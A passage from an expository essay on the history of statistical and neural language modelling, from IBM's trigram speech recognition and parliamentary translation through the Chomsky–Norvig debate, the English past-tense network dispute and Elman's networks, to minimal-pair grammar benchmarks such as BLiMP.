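Suppose the weights, which add up to one, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that "sign the affidavit" never occurred in the training text. If "affidavit" follows "the" once in a thousand times and makes up one word in 100,000, its probability after "sign the" is 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.00001, or about 0.0003. That is small, but the acoustic evidence can outweigh it.

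The IBM team had promised management a version that ran in nearly real time by 1984, and they delivered it. The system, Tangora, needed a pause after every word and separate training for each speaker, so it still fell far short of the machine that Pierce had called impossible.

### Translation from parliamentary records

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. The formula treats the French sentence as a distorted version of an English sentence the speaker had in mind. The program had no dictionary and learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. For each English word, it estimated how many French words the word tends to produce, which ones, and where in the sentence they end up. In the 1990 article by Brown and colleagues, the estimated probability that "hear" becomes "bravo" was 0.99,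 because in parliament, politicians mostly used the word to shout "Hear, hear!".

Researchers at IBM tested a statistical translation system with a 1,000-word vocabulary on 73 French sentences and judged 48 per cent of the translations acceptable. Correcting the output took about 60 per cent fewer keystrokes than translating from scratch. An anonymous reviewer of the group's first conference submission, in 1988, had written that experts universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science."

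Statistical translation did not at first outperform rule-based systems as clearly as later accounts suggest. In a 1993 ARPA evaluation, judges compared IBM's statistical system with Systran, a commercial program built on decades of hand-written rules. IBM's system was slightly more fluent (0.58 against 0.54 on a scale from zero to one), but Systran preserved more of the meaning (0.74 against 0.67). Still, IBM had been working on its system for only six years, and a statistical system can improve with more text instead of the additional rules that a rule-based system needs.

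Liberman gives much of the credit for what came next to the competitions that DARPA, as ARPA was then called, ran from 1986. Research groups worked on the same data and were scored automatically by a measure DARPA had fixed in advance. Researchers complained that it felt like kindergarten, but the method allowed many small improvements to accumulate. By 2010 speech recognition and machine translation were, in Liberman's words, "quite workable in many applications". The German engineer Hermann Ney, listing the lessons of thirty years of speech recognition in *Statistical Methods* (2009), rated the contribution of phonetics and linguistics as "small". Pierce had expected science to come first and engineering to follow. According to a 2008 post on the blog Earning My Turns, ALPAC had got the future of the field "exactly wrong", since statistical translation was flourishing while few linguists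 used computers or large text collections.

### Jelinek's remark about linguists

The best-known comment on this history is a joke that Jelinek made at a workshop in 1988. The wording is uncertain, but one version is "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives the milder "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" and notes that nobody wrote the remark down at the time. *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics* (Cox 2010) traces it to a 1988 paper that Jelinek may never have published.

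Jelinek accepted the remark as his but tried to correct the impression it left. He titled a 2004 prize lecture "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists". In his 2009 account, no one was fired. Three linguists had joined the speech group on a temporary transfer, and they returned to their own department around the time the group took up natural speech. One of them, Stan Petrick, had said "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", which became a standing joke.

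Jelinek wanted grammar to help more than the joke suggests. According to Liberman, in a comment on Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), Jelinek's favourite adjective for n-gram models was "moronic". His team was sure that a grammatical model would do better, and in 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark up a large number of English sentences with their structures. He wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguists to do this, because he thought their mistakes would cancel out. The team also tried predicting words from the parts of speech of the preceding words, but was disappointed that this did not help. Jelinek's group did not reject linguistic structure on principle; it tried several times to use it, but the trigram model was hard to beat.

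### Why the alliance over unification grammars lapsed

Some computational linguists did try to build linguistic theory directly into programs. *Linguistics and Language Models* (Rogers, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 talk by Mark Johnson, who thinks linguistics and computational linguistics were closest in the 1980s, when they shared unification grammars such as Lexical Functional Grammar and Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar. In these grammars, each word carries a bundle of features, and two phrases can combine only if their features are compatible. "The dog" is singular and "barks" requires a singular subject, so they can combine, but "the dogs" and "barks" cannot. Researchers could write down a linguistic theory in this form and run it as a program.

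Johnson says that the close relationship proved impractical for both scientific and sociological reasons. One scientific difficulty was that a program needs probabilities to choose among the hundreds of readings that Abney had found in ordinary sentences. But Abney showed in 1997 that the usual way to estimate them, counting how often each rule occurs, gives wrong results in a unification grammar. Suppose that two thirds of the sentences in a collection have singular subjects and singular verbs, and one third have plural ones. Counting subjects and verbs separately gives each a two-thirds chance of being singular. Multiplying these chances gives 4/9 for the singular sentences and 1/9 for the plural ones, and the rest of the probability goes to combinations that clash. If the program discards the clashes and rescales, it predicts that 80 per cent of sentences are singular, when the true figure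 is 67 per cent. Better estimation methods exist, but they require much more computation, and n-gram models did not have this problem.

Johnson believes today's neural models do not need a built-in parser inspired by linguistics, because they have huge training sets and long contexts. He thinks linguists can now contribute mainly by evaluating the models and explaining how they work.

### Chomsky and Norvig in 2011

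In May 2011, MIT held a symposium called "Brains, Minds and Machines" for its 150th anniversary. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the idea that cognitive science was moving towards learning from massive amounts of statistical information. Language Log's transcript, *Keynote Panel*, includes Chomsky's full answer, which had two parts.

Chomsky said that the successes he knew of combined statistics with properties of language. His example was how a child finds words in a continuous stream of speech. In 1955 he had assumed that a learner could place word boundaries wherever the next sound is hard to predict, since sounds are easier to predict inside a word than at its end. Charles Yang later showed that in a language like English this method finds syllables rather than words. It works much better if the learner also assumes that each word has a single peak of stress.

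He then turned to statistical work that ignores the structure of language. He said it succeeds only in a sense that is "novel in the history of science", by approximating unanalysed data. He argued that, with enough statistics, someone could film bees swarming and predict their next move better than a bee scientist could, or film the leaves outside his office window and predict what would happen next better than the physics department could. Neither the bee scientists nor the physicists would care, because they want to understand why things happen.

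Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities. In his reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he agreed that engineering success is not the sole goal or measure of science, but said that such success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He denied that Chomsky's opponents had invented a new notion of success. He reviewed an issue of *Science*, an issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that all of the work was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, though he admitted that this was subjective and that he might be biased.

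He also argued that a neat principle, such as the spelling rule "I before E except after C", can be a worse guide than the data. In a trillion words of English, "I before E" alone is right 79 per cent of the time, and adding the exception lowers this to 75 per cent, because of words like "science" and "species".

Norvig thought the real disagreement was between two cultures of statistical modelling that the statistician Leo Breiman had described in 2001. In the "data modelling" culture, which Breiman thought included 98 per cent of statisticians, researchers assume that nature works by some fairly simple mechanism and use data to estimate its parameters. In the "algorithmic modelling" culture, they look for any function that predicts new cases well, however complicated, and do not claim that nature works the same way. Breiman, who belonged to the second culture, complained that conclusions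 in the first are about the model, and may be false of the world if the model fits badly. Norvig placed Chomsky at the far end of the first culture, as someone who keeps the simple model and gives up on fitting the data. This is unfair in one respect, because Chomsky does want his theories to fit data, namely judgements about carefully chosen sentences.

In *Straw men and Bee Science*, on Language Log, Liberman, a former student of Chomsky's, granted that Chomsky's remarks were entirely correct on one reading, since science does aim at explanation and often has to simplify. But he thought bee science was a bad example. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, began studying bees because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory studies that they were colour-blind. Von Frisch thought this absurd, given the colours of flowers, and went out to watch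 bees. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent each of its 25 days. Liberman thought bee science suffered from too few observations. As late as 2005, researchers who wanted to track bees in flight had to glue a radar transponder to each one, and they managed to track only 17.

In an earlier Language Log post, *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, Liberman described statistical language technology as a set of new tools for studying language, like the microscope and the telescope, rather than as a rival to linguistics. This comparison does not address whether the models resemble anything in a speaker's mind.

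### What the performance of a system can show

Working systems did refute some claims about what statistical methods could do. Chomsky had dismissed the probability of a sentence as useless, but dictation systems choose between word strings by estimating that probability. Pierce's claim that general speech recognition needed a native speaker's knowledge of English also looked wrong by 2010.

IBM's results do not refute the narrower claims about syntax, because they give no reason to think that a trigram model can connect a verb with a distant subject. Such failures barely affect the overall error rate, since the constructions that interest linguists are rare. If one word in 500 depended on a long-distance connection and a recogniser got every one of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

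In a 2005 speech that Liberman's post reproduces, the computational linguist Martin Kay had offered an explanation of why simple counts worked so well. Kay said that many sentences remain ambiguous after grammatical analysis, and that choosing the right reading requires knowledge of the world. Statistics about neighbouring words stand in for that knowledge, so he called them an "ignorance model". On this account, the engineers succeeded at a task that grammarians had never promised to do. That is true of Chomsky, but less true of the linguists who had expected their grammars to drive machine translation.

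Chomsky's answer to Pinker mixed a claim about what statistical methods can do with a claim about whether their successes matter to linguistics. He said he knew of no successes that did not build in properties of language. IBM's translation system appears to refute this, but he had already set such cases aside as successes only in "a very odd sense". If success means explaining language, no translation score can count against him, but he also cannot use the supposed lack of successes as evidence that statistical methods fail.

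Norvig is right that engineering success is relevant evidence, but the evidence is weak. Breiman himself stressed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If so, good predictions do not show which model, if any, resembles what goes on in a speaker's head. At the seminar where Johnson spoke, the computational linguist Philip Resnik made the related point that medical researchers study cancer in mice and heart disease in rats because they have independent reasons to think those animals resemble humans in the relevant respects. Seeing the same symptom in an animal would not be enough. Norvig himself wrote that nobody proposes Markov models alone as a serious model of how people use language.

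Norvig's better argument for relevance, which does not depend on performance, is that any listener, human or machine, hears a noisy signal and has to work out what the speaker probably meant. IBM's formula describes the ideal solution to this problem. Norvig pointed out that Chomsky had always concentrated on producing sentences, where a speaker already knows the message and probabilities seem unnecessary.

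### The bitter lesson and the steam engine

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Speech recognition was one of his main examples, along with chess, Go and computer vision. He wrote that statistical methods had won the ARPA competition of the 1970s, which oversimplifies what happened, given Harpy's result. But the long-run trend he described is real and has become clearer since.

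As advice to engineers, the lesson implies nothing about how people know a language. But Sutton also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. This directly challenges generative linguistics, which looks for simple principles behind what speakers know. The history of speech recognition does not establish Sutton's claim, because a mind could have a simple structure that engineers never found or that did not help them transcribe office correspondence.

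Futrell and Mahowald make a more hopeful comparison, between language models and the steam engine. Engineers had working steam engines long before there was a science of thermodynamics. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on efficiency that applies to every heat engine, whatever its design, and his result became one of the foundations of the new science. Language models might likewise lead linguists to principles that hold for any system that uses language. The comparison holds only if language models and speakers obey the same principles, as all heat engines do, and Chomsky's side denies that they do.

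## Small neural networks and the dispute over the English past tense

In the 1980s a group of psychologists claimed that a small neural network resembled a child learning to talk. The engineers at IBM had made no such claim about their speech recogniser, which was another kind of statistical learner. The psychologists chose to make their case with the past tense of English verbs, where anyone could check it.

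English-speaking children learn the past tense in roughly three stages. At first they correctly use a few past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they start saying "comed" and "goed", and they can also add the regular ending to a verb an experimenter has just invented, turning "rick" into "ricked". Eventually they return to "came" and keep the regular ending for new verbs. Children rarely hear anyone say "comed", so psychologists took the second stage as strong evidence that children discover a rule.

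In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that contained no rules but went through the same stages as children learning the past tense. They compared it to a honeycomb. A geometric rule describes the cells, but the wax contains no such rule, and the cells get their shape from balls of wax pressing against each other.

### How the 1986 network worked

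The network had 460 input units for the verb's stem and 460 output units for its past tense. To represent words of different lengths with a fixed number of units, the two psychologists cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes #kA, kAm and Am#, where # marks the edge of the word. One unit per triple would have required about two billion connections, so they described each sound by a few features, such as being a vowel or being made at the back of the mouth. Each unit stood for three features, one for each sound in a triple. The unit for "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant" turns on for the middle triple of both "came" and "pit", so what the network learns about one word carries over to similar words.

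Each input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 connections, all with an initial strength of zero. An output unit adds up the strengths of its connections from the active inputs and comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sum − threshold) / T))

where T controls how random the response is. If the sum exceeds the threshold by 45 and T is 15, the unit comes on about 95 per cent of the time. After each verb, the training procedure compares every output unit with the correct answer. If a unit was off and should have been on, its connections from the active inputs each go up by one and its threshold goes down by one. If it was on and should have been off, the changes are reversed. Units that were right stay as they are.

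Rumelhart and McClelland explained errors like "comed" with a toy network that had to learn 18 patterns, 17 that followed a rule and one exception. They first trained it on the exception and one regular pattern, and it learned both reasonably well, since two patterns aren't enough to show which is the exception. Then they added the other 16. After ten rounds the network applied the rule to the exception too, because 17 of every 18 training examples strengthened the rule. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. Once it made few errors on the regular patterns, training on those patterns changed its connections little, and training on the exception could gradually adjust the connections it needed. After 500 rounds the network got nearly everything right.

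The real training followed the same plan. The network first trained on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. It then trained on those ten plus 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, for another 190 rounds. Just after this change, regularised forms of the common irregular verbs became stronger than the correct ones and stayed stronger for about 20 rounds. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

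The harder test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had never seen. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", as well as the regularised forms of both verbs. It never used the wrong version of the regular ending, which sounds like "t" in "walked", "d" in "jogged" and "id" in "patted". But it also produced "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

The network gave the correct form as a strong response for 60 of the 72 regular verbs in this set, or 83 per cent. For 12 of those 60 it also gave at least one wrong form, so the correct form was the only strong response for 48 verbs, or 67 per cent. Of the remaining 12 verbs, six got only wrong forms and six, including "jump" and "soak", got no strong response. The network's designers stressed the 83 per cent figure, and their critics stressed the 67 per cent figure.

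Rumelhart and McClelland argued that children do not apply rules perfectly either, since young children in a 1958 experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. They concluded that a child can learn the past tense without working out any rules, or even discovering that rules exist.

### Pinker and Prince's objections to this network

In 1988, Pinker and Prince answered with *On Language and Connectionism*, a very detailed critique of the model. Connectionism explains the mind by networks of simple units. Some of their objections concern design choices that a better network could avoid.

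They first objected to the network's use of triples of sounds. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. Both consist of the same five triples, so the network represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although speakers often swap neighbouring sounds like these over the centuries, as when "brid" became "bird".

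They also objected to the results on new verbs. Adults have no trouble forming the past tense of "soak", and a model of how children learn has to explain how they become adults who don't make these errors.

Their most damaging point concerned the training schedule. The network started to regularise irregular verbs when the share of regular verbs in its training data jumped from 20 to 80 per cent. Pinker and Prince checked transcripts of four children and found that regular verbs made up about half of each child's vocabulary throughout, with no jump before the errors began. In 49 hours of recordings from the home of one of the children, Eve, adults used irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones. Children also say "foots" after a period of saying "feet", even though irregular plurals never outnumber regular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted in their 1986 chapter that the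 schedule exaggerated the change, but argued that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some stage. That defence works only if the proportion of regular verbs also rises, and in these children it didn't.

The critics instead proposed that young children have not yet connected "come" with "came" and so have no pairs to learn a pattern from. The network produces "ated" by blending "ate" and "eated", but the critics similarly thought that the child mistakes "ate" for a stem. This also fits children's occasional "wenting". They cited evidence that the errors mostly disappear when an adult supplies the correct stem first.

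Pinker and Prince accepted that the network handled two other patterns in children's errors, but argued that rules could do so too. They sketched a learner that turns each pair of present and past forms into a tiny rule, merges rules that make the same change, and strengthens a rule with each verb that fits it. Such a learner would also waver between "came" and "comed".

### Objections that reach other networks

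The remaining objections apply to any network that represents a word only as a bundle of features. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". Adding features for meaning would help little, since "hit", "strike" and "slap" mean similar things but form their past tenses in three different ways. The past tense depends on which word it is and how that word was formed. A baseball player "flied out" because this verb comes from the noun "fly", and verbs made from nouns take the regular ending even when they sound like irregular ones.

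A related problem is that the regular rule applies to any stem, whatever sounds it contains, but the network had no representation of "any stem". It had associated the ending with the particular sounds in its training examples, which may be why it failed on "jump". Many languages also form words by copying a whole stem, and a network of this kind can learn to copy particular sounds but cannot learn a general rule for copying any stem.

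The network could also learn rules that no human language has. It would learn to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as to leave words unchanged. A model that learns such rules as easily as those found in human languages cannot explain why no language has them. Critics later made the same objection to large language models.

Finally, the network formed the past tense in one step, while linguists divide the process into several. The three sounds of the regular past ending also occur in adjectives such as "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed", and plurals follow almost the same pattern in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses". Linguists can state the pattern once, as a fact about which sounds English allows next to each other, but if each ending had its own network, each network would have to learn it anew.

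Pinker and Prince proposed replacing the network with a rule and a memory. The rule adds "d" to any stem, and the "d" becomes "t" or "id" where English pronunciation requires it. Irregular forms are stored individually, and a stored form blocks the rule. People remember frequent and similar things better, which explains why irregular verbs are often very common or come in families such as "blow, grow, throw".

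Pinker and Prince thought a network with more layers might escape their objections, but that it might do so only by implementing the rules in different hardware. This reply could have made their theory impossible to refute, but they said what would count against it. If a network's organisation came from simple units and training alone, and nobody had arranged the units to suit a linguistic theory, then rules would be only a summary of its behaviour. In 1988 they saw no reason to expect this, but admitted they had not shown it to be impossible.

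### Elman's network and word classes

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the psychologist Jeffrey Elman dropped the triples of sounds and used a network that read one item at a time and was trained only to predict the next. At each step, the network copied the state of its middle layer into a set of "context" units and fed that copy back in with the next item, so its response to a word depended on the words before it.

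In the best-known experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate", and joined them with no marks between them. Each word had an arbitrary code of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, so the codes for "cat" and "mouse" were no more alike than the codes for "cat" and "eat". The network could not predict the next word exactly, since many words can follow "woman", so the best it could do was learn which kinds of word were likely.

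After training the network, Elman recorded the state of its middle layer for each word, averaged over all the word's occurrences, and grouped words with similar states. Nouns separated from verbs. Within the nouns, living things separated from objects, and humans from animals. Within the verbs, those that need an object separated from those that never take one. He then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and without further training the network treated it much as it had treated "man".

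Elman's network formed word classes from prediction alone, as Pereira's model did later, so it bears directly on Chomsky's argument from "colorless green ideas". It also revives Zellig Harris's idea that the distribution of words reveals their categories, and adds the learning mechanism that Harris lacked. But Elman's program built its sentences from templates like "human, verb of destruction, breakable thing", so the classes were in the data for a good statistical learner to find. The result leaves open whether they can be found as easily in real speech.

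In a 1991 sequel, Elman trained a similar network on sentences with relative clauses, where a verb may be several words from its subject, and it learned to predict the right form of the verb. In an overview of connectionism, Thomas and McClelland (2007) chose this model and the past-tense network as two of the three early models that best show connectionism's key properties.

### Doubts outside generative linguistics

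Elman's network had a vocabulary of only 29 words, and such small scale worried researchers who liked statistical explanations of language. Futrell and Mahowald quote two groups of them. Nick Chater and colleagues, who favoured probabilistic models, wrote in 2006 that connectionist simulations usually rely on small artificial languages and "often scale poorly". In 2011 Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, who modelled learning as probabilistic inference, contrasted connectionism with a "strong consensus" that "symbols and structures are essential for thought". In the same year Berwick and colleagues, on the generative side, doubted that recurrent networks could do much better than bigram models.

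The evidence at the time supported the sceptics. A leading recurrent network of 2011 wrote phrases like "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests", and its developers were pleased with how grammatical it was. The sceptics wrongly treated poor scaling as a lasting property of the approach, when much of it came from a shortage of computing power. Few people on any side expected the later success of neural language models.

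### The past tense with modern networks

The argument over verbs continued without a clear result. McClelland and Patterson argued that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that a verb's sound and meaning affect how they use it, whereas a rule should appear suddenly and apply regardless of either. Some patients have more trouble with regular verbs and others with irregular ones, which suggests two mechanisms, but some researchers questioned that evidence. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was unclear who had "won", but that the study of language had absorbed the model's central ideas about statistical structure.

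Kirov and Cotterell (2018) revisited the dispute in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. They thought the 1988 critique had been so successful that many linguists still dismissed neural networks because of a long-outdated model. They used a design from machine translation, in which one recurrent network reads the stem sound by sound and another writes out the past tense the same way, looking back at the stem as needed. This design keeps sounds in order, so it has no trouble with "albalbal". The model had no built-in phonetic features and had to learn which sounds behave alike.

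The network learned its training verbs almost perfectly and gave the right ending to nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. It got most of the unseen irregular verbs wrong, as would anyone who had never heard "went". These results answer the objections about performance and encoding, and by the 1988 test they count in favour of networks, since nobody had arranged the units to suit a theory of English. They do not answer the objection about "ring" and "wring", because a network given only sounds cannot tell the two verbs apart.

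Kirov and Cotterell had weaker evidence that the network's errors and preferences resembled people's. They had compared it with human judgements of invented verbs that the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had collected for a 2003 study. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting points and found that its agreement with those judgements varied a lot between runs. Even when they pooled the runs, treating each as one participant in an experiment, the network agreed with people less well than Albright and Hayes's own model did. That model learns many rules of differing strength from examples, much like the learner that the critics had sketched in 1988. But it uses such rules for both regular and irregular verbs, so its success does not support a strict division between rule and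 memory either.

English is also a poor test of whether a learner has a rule or only follows the majority, because the regular ending is by far the most common. German plurals are a better test, since no single ending dominates and some linguists regard the rare "-s" as the default. In 2020 Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez asked German speakers for the plurals of invented nouns and gave the same nouns to a network of the 2018 type. The speakers varied a great deal, and they favoured certain less common endings for nouns that sounded unusual. The network mostly used the most common ending for the type of noun and did not reproduce this pattern.

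### Pater's proposal and the replies

In a 2019 article in *Language*, the journal of the Linguistic Society of America, the phonologist Joe Pater proposed combining generative linguistics with neural network research. The article, *Generative Linguistics and Neural Networks at 60*, dates both traditions to 1957, when Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* and Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, the ancestor of the 1986 network. Pater thought each tradition could supply what the other lacked, because generative linguists had not fulfilled their promise to explain how children learn language and neural modellers had no adequate account of linguistic structure.

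The two sides had already combined their ideas successfully. Paul Smolensky, one of the early connectionists, had helped develop a type of grammar in which constraints have numerical weights, like connections in a network. He and Alan Prince, co-author of the 1988 critique, then created Optimality Theory, in which languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. It became a dominant approach to the study of sound patterns.

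*Language* printed six replies. Christopher Potts accepted the proposal and extended it to the study of meaning. Tal Linzen, who had already tested networks on subject–verb agreement, also accepted it. He thought linguists could design controlled tests for language technology, and networks could show whether a learner needs a particular inborn constraint. Lisa Pearl welcomed a merger, especially if researchers could interpret the networks well enough to draw new theories from them.

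Ewan Dunbar was sympathetic but saw a gap in the plan. A linguist who wants to know whether a network can learn to represent sentences as trees has only a long list of numbers after training, and no agreed way to tell whether those numbers represent a tree. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz warned that no learner succeeds without biases, and that a network's biases are just harder to see than a grammarian's. They wanted linguists to rely on mathematical results about which kinds of language are learnable.

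Iris Berent and Gary Marcus rejected Pater's call for reconciliation because they thought it hid a real disagreement. Generative linguistics has assumed from the start that the mind manipulates structured symbols, and in their view most neural networks are built on the assumption that it does not. They argued that if the mind works like those networks, generative linguistics needs radical revision, and if it doesn't, models with structured symbols must replace the networks.

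Their choice is fair for the networks of 1986, which had no structure and could not acquire any. It leaves out networks that start without symbols and develop something equivalent in training, a possibility the critics of 1988 had allowed for. Dunbar's problem is how to tell whether a given network has done this, and linguists were only starting to work on it in 2019.

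## Testing trained models on grammatical sentence pairs

Minimal pairs are a simple way to test whether a network has learned a grammatical rule, and researchers have now tested models on hundreds of thousands of them. The results bear on two sceptical claims that generative linguists published in 2011 and 2015, shortly before neural language models improved. Futrell and Mahowald cite both as claims that later events made outdated, but their descriptions don't quite match the original papers.

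### The claims of 2011 and 2015

In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained simple models on about 10,000 sentences that adults had spoken to children. They tested the models on pairs like "Is the boy who is hungry nearby?" and "Is the boy who hungry is nearby?". A bigram model chose the grammatical question 96 times out of 100, which seemed to weaken the poverty of the stimulus argument.

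Following earlier work by Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues, Berwick and colleagues (2011) answered that the model had succeeded by accident. "Who is" is a common word pair partly because of questions like "Who is that?", where "who" is a question word rather than a relative pronoun. When they relabelled the "who" and "that" of relative clauses as separate words, the bigram model's score fell to 69 per cent. On a harder set of sentences it fell to 20 per cent, with many ties.

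Reali and Christiansen had also trained a recurrent network like Elman's. Berwick and colleagues retrained it and found that after an opening like "Is the boy who" it favoured a verb over an adjective by 0.184 to 0.055. After a pronoun alone the figures were 0.173 and 0.055, so the earlier words had made almost no difference. They concluded that one "would not go too far wrong" in using bigrams as a stand-in for this network, and that it "remains to be seen" how such a network would handle "Is the boy who was holding his plate crying?". This passage is the source of the general doubt about recurrent networks that Futrell and Mahowald attribute to Berwick and colleagues. The measurements are convincing for this small network but cover no others.

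The 2015 claim comes from *Structures, Not Strings*, a review by Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, including Chomsky and Berwick. Futrell and Mahowald link it to "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" and its ungrammatical counterpart about the mechanics. The review uses this pair to show that English has no direct way to ask a sensible question about the number of mechanics, which the reviewers took as evidence that grammar is not designed for communication. That point is unrelated to statistics. The two questions also ask about different things, so they would make a poor test of a language model.

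The review does make equally strong claims about statistics elsewhere. One concerns sentences like "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to", where "which politician" belongs both after "in" and after "to". Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it is possible only when the second is there too, so "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to Jane" is ungrammatical. Speakers know this although they almost never hear such sentences. Everaert and colleagues wrote that applying statistical tools to huge collections of text to work out how parasitic gaps behave "will not work".

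They also ran examples through Google Translate. It translated the Dutch for "Is the husband of my aunt kissing the woman?" as "Shore man of my aunt's wife?", because the Dutch word for "kisses" also means "coast". They blamed the system's reliance on strings of words. The system descended from IBM's translation formula, and Google began replacing it with a neural network the following year.

### How a sentence pair controls for everything else

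A model can't be tested on grammar by checking whether it gives every grammatical sentence a higher probability than every ungrammatical one, because sentences that are long, implausible or made of rare words get low probabilities even when they are grammatical. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

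A minimal pair removes these influences. In the pair about the keys to the cabinet, the probability of everything before the verb cancels out. What remains is mainly the comparison between

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) and P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

A model might still give "is" a higher probability than "are" because "is" is the more common word. Researchers control for this by testing four sentences, which combine both subjects with both verbs. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.03 after "The keys to the cabinet", but gives "are" 0.04 and "is" 0.10 after "The key to the cabinet". The odds of "are" against "is" are 2 with the plural subject and 0.4 with the singular one. Changing the subject from singular to plural therefore multiplies the odds by five, and the general frequency of the two verbs does not affect that number. Psychologists design reading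 experiments in the same way, but measure reading time instead of probability.

### From agreement to BLiMP

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg published the first influential study of this kind in 2016. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with a better memory than Elman's, on sentences from Wikipedia. A network trained specifically to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural made errors in fewer than 1 per cent of sentences. When four nouns that differed in number from the subject came between it and the verb, the error rate rose to about 18 per cent. A network trained only to predict the next word, as a language model is, made about eight times as many errors overall. The three were sympathetic to neural networks but underestimated them when they concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to teach a network dependencies such as subject-verb agreement.

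In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, including Linzen, got much better results from LSTMs trained only on word prediction in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. To check that the networks were not relying on meaning or familiar phrases, they also tested them on sentences whose content words had been replaced with random words of the same type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", in the spirit of "colorless green ideas". The Italian network chose the right verb form in about 92 per cent of the original sentences and 86 per cent of the nonsense ones, compared with about 95 and 88 per cent for Italian speakers. The English network scored lower, at 81 and 74 per cent.

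Rebecca Marvin and Linzen revived some of the pessimism the same year. They generated a very large set of sentence pairs from templates to control exactly what came between subject and verb. When a phrase like "to the cabinets" intervened, their LSTM was right 57 per cent of the time, where chance was 50. People scored 85 per cent. GPT-2 later did much better on sentences of this type. According to Futrell and Mahowald, it preferred the right verb every time when the subject was plural and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. It had most trouble with sentences like "The key to the old cabinets is", where a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller had found in 1991 that English speakers also make most of their agreement errors on sentences of this type.

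Subject–verb agreement is a fairly simple rule, so other researchers tested models on the constructions that generative linguists care about most. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the word "what" is a filler, and the missing object after "devoured" is a gap. The sentence becomes ungrammatical without the filler, as in "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise", or without the gap, as in "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle at sunrise". If a network has learned this connection, "what" should make a missing object less surprising and an ordinary object more surprising. In 2018, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues, including Futrell, found both effects in LSTMs, even when many words separated the filler from the gap. The effects should disappear inside islands, the parts of a sentence that a gap cannot occupy, such as the second half of "his car and his bike". They did so for several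 types of island, though not all.

In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues created BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs that cover 12 areas of grammar. The table gives some of their results, as the percentage of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher than the ungrammatical one.

| | Five-word n-gram model | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
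| All 67 sets | 61 | 70 | 82 | 89 |
| Irregular verb forms | 80 | 89 | 84 | 97 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 60 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| Fillers and gaps | 60 | 74 | 81 | 87 |
| Islands | 57 | 47 | 71 | 85 |

GPT-2 scored nearly as well as people on agreement but well below them on islands, where the LSTM scored slightly below chance. Islands are a standard example in arguments for Universal Grammar, so generative linguists would have expected the models to do poorly on them.

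### Other languages and newer models

Most of this work uses English, but English results alone cannot show whether a network learned the island constraints from text or whether networks of that design are bad at handling gaps in certain positions. Norwegian helps separate these explanations because it allows gaps in some places where English forbids them. In 2023 Anastasia Kobzeva and colleagues reported that LSTMs trained on Norwegian had learned this more permissive pattern. The networks' behaviour therefore depended on the language, as expected if they learn the constraints from text.

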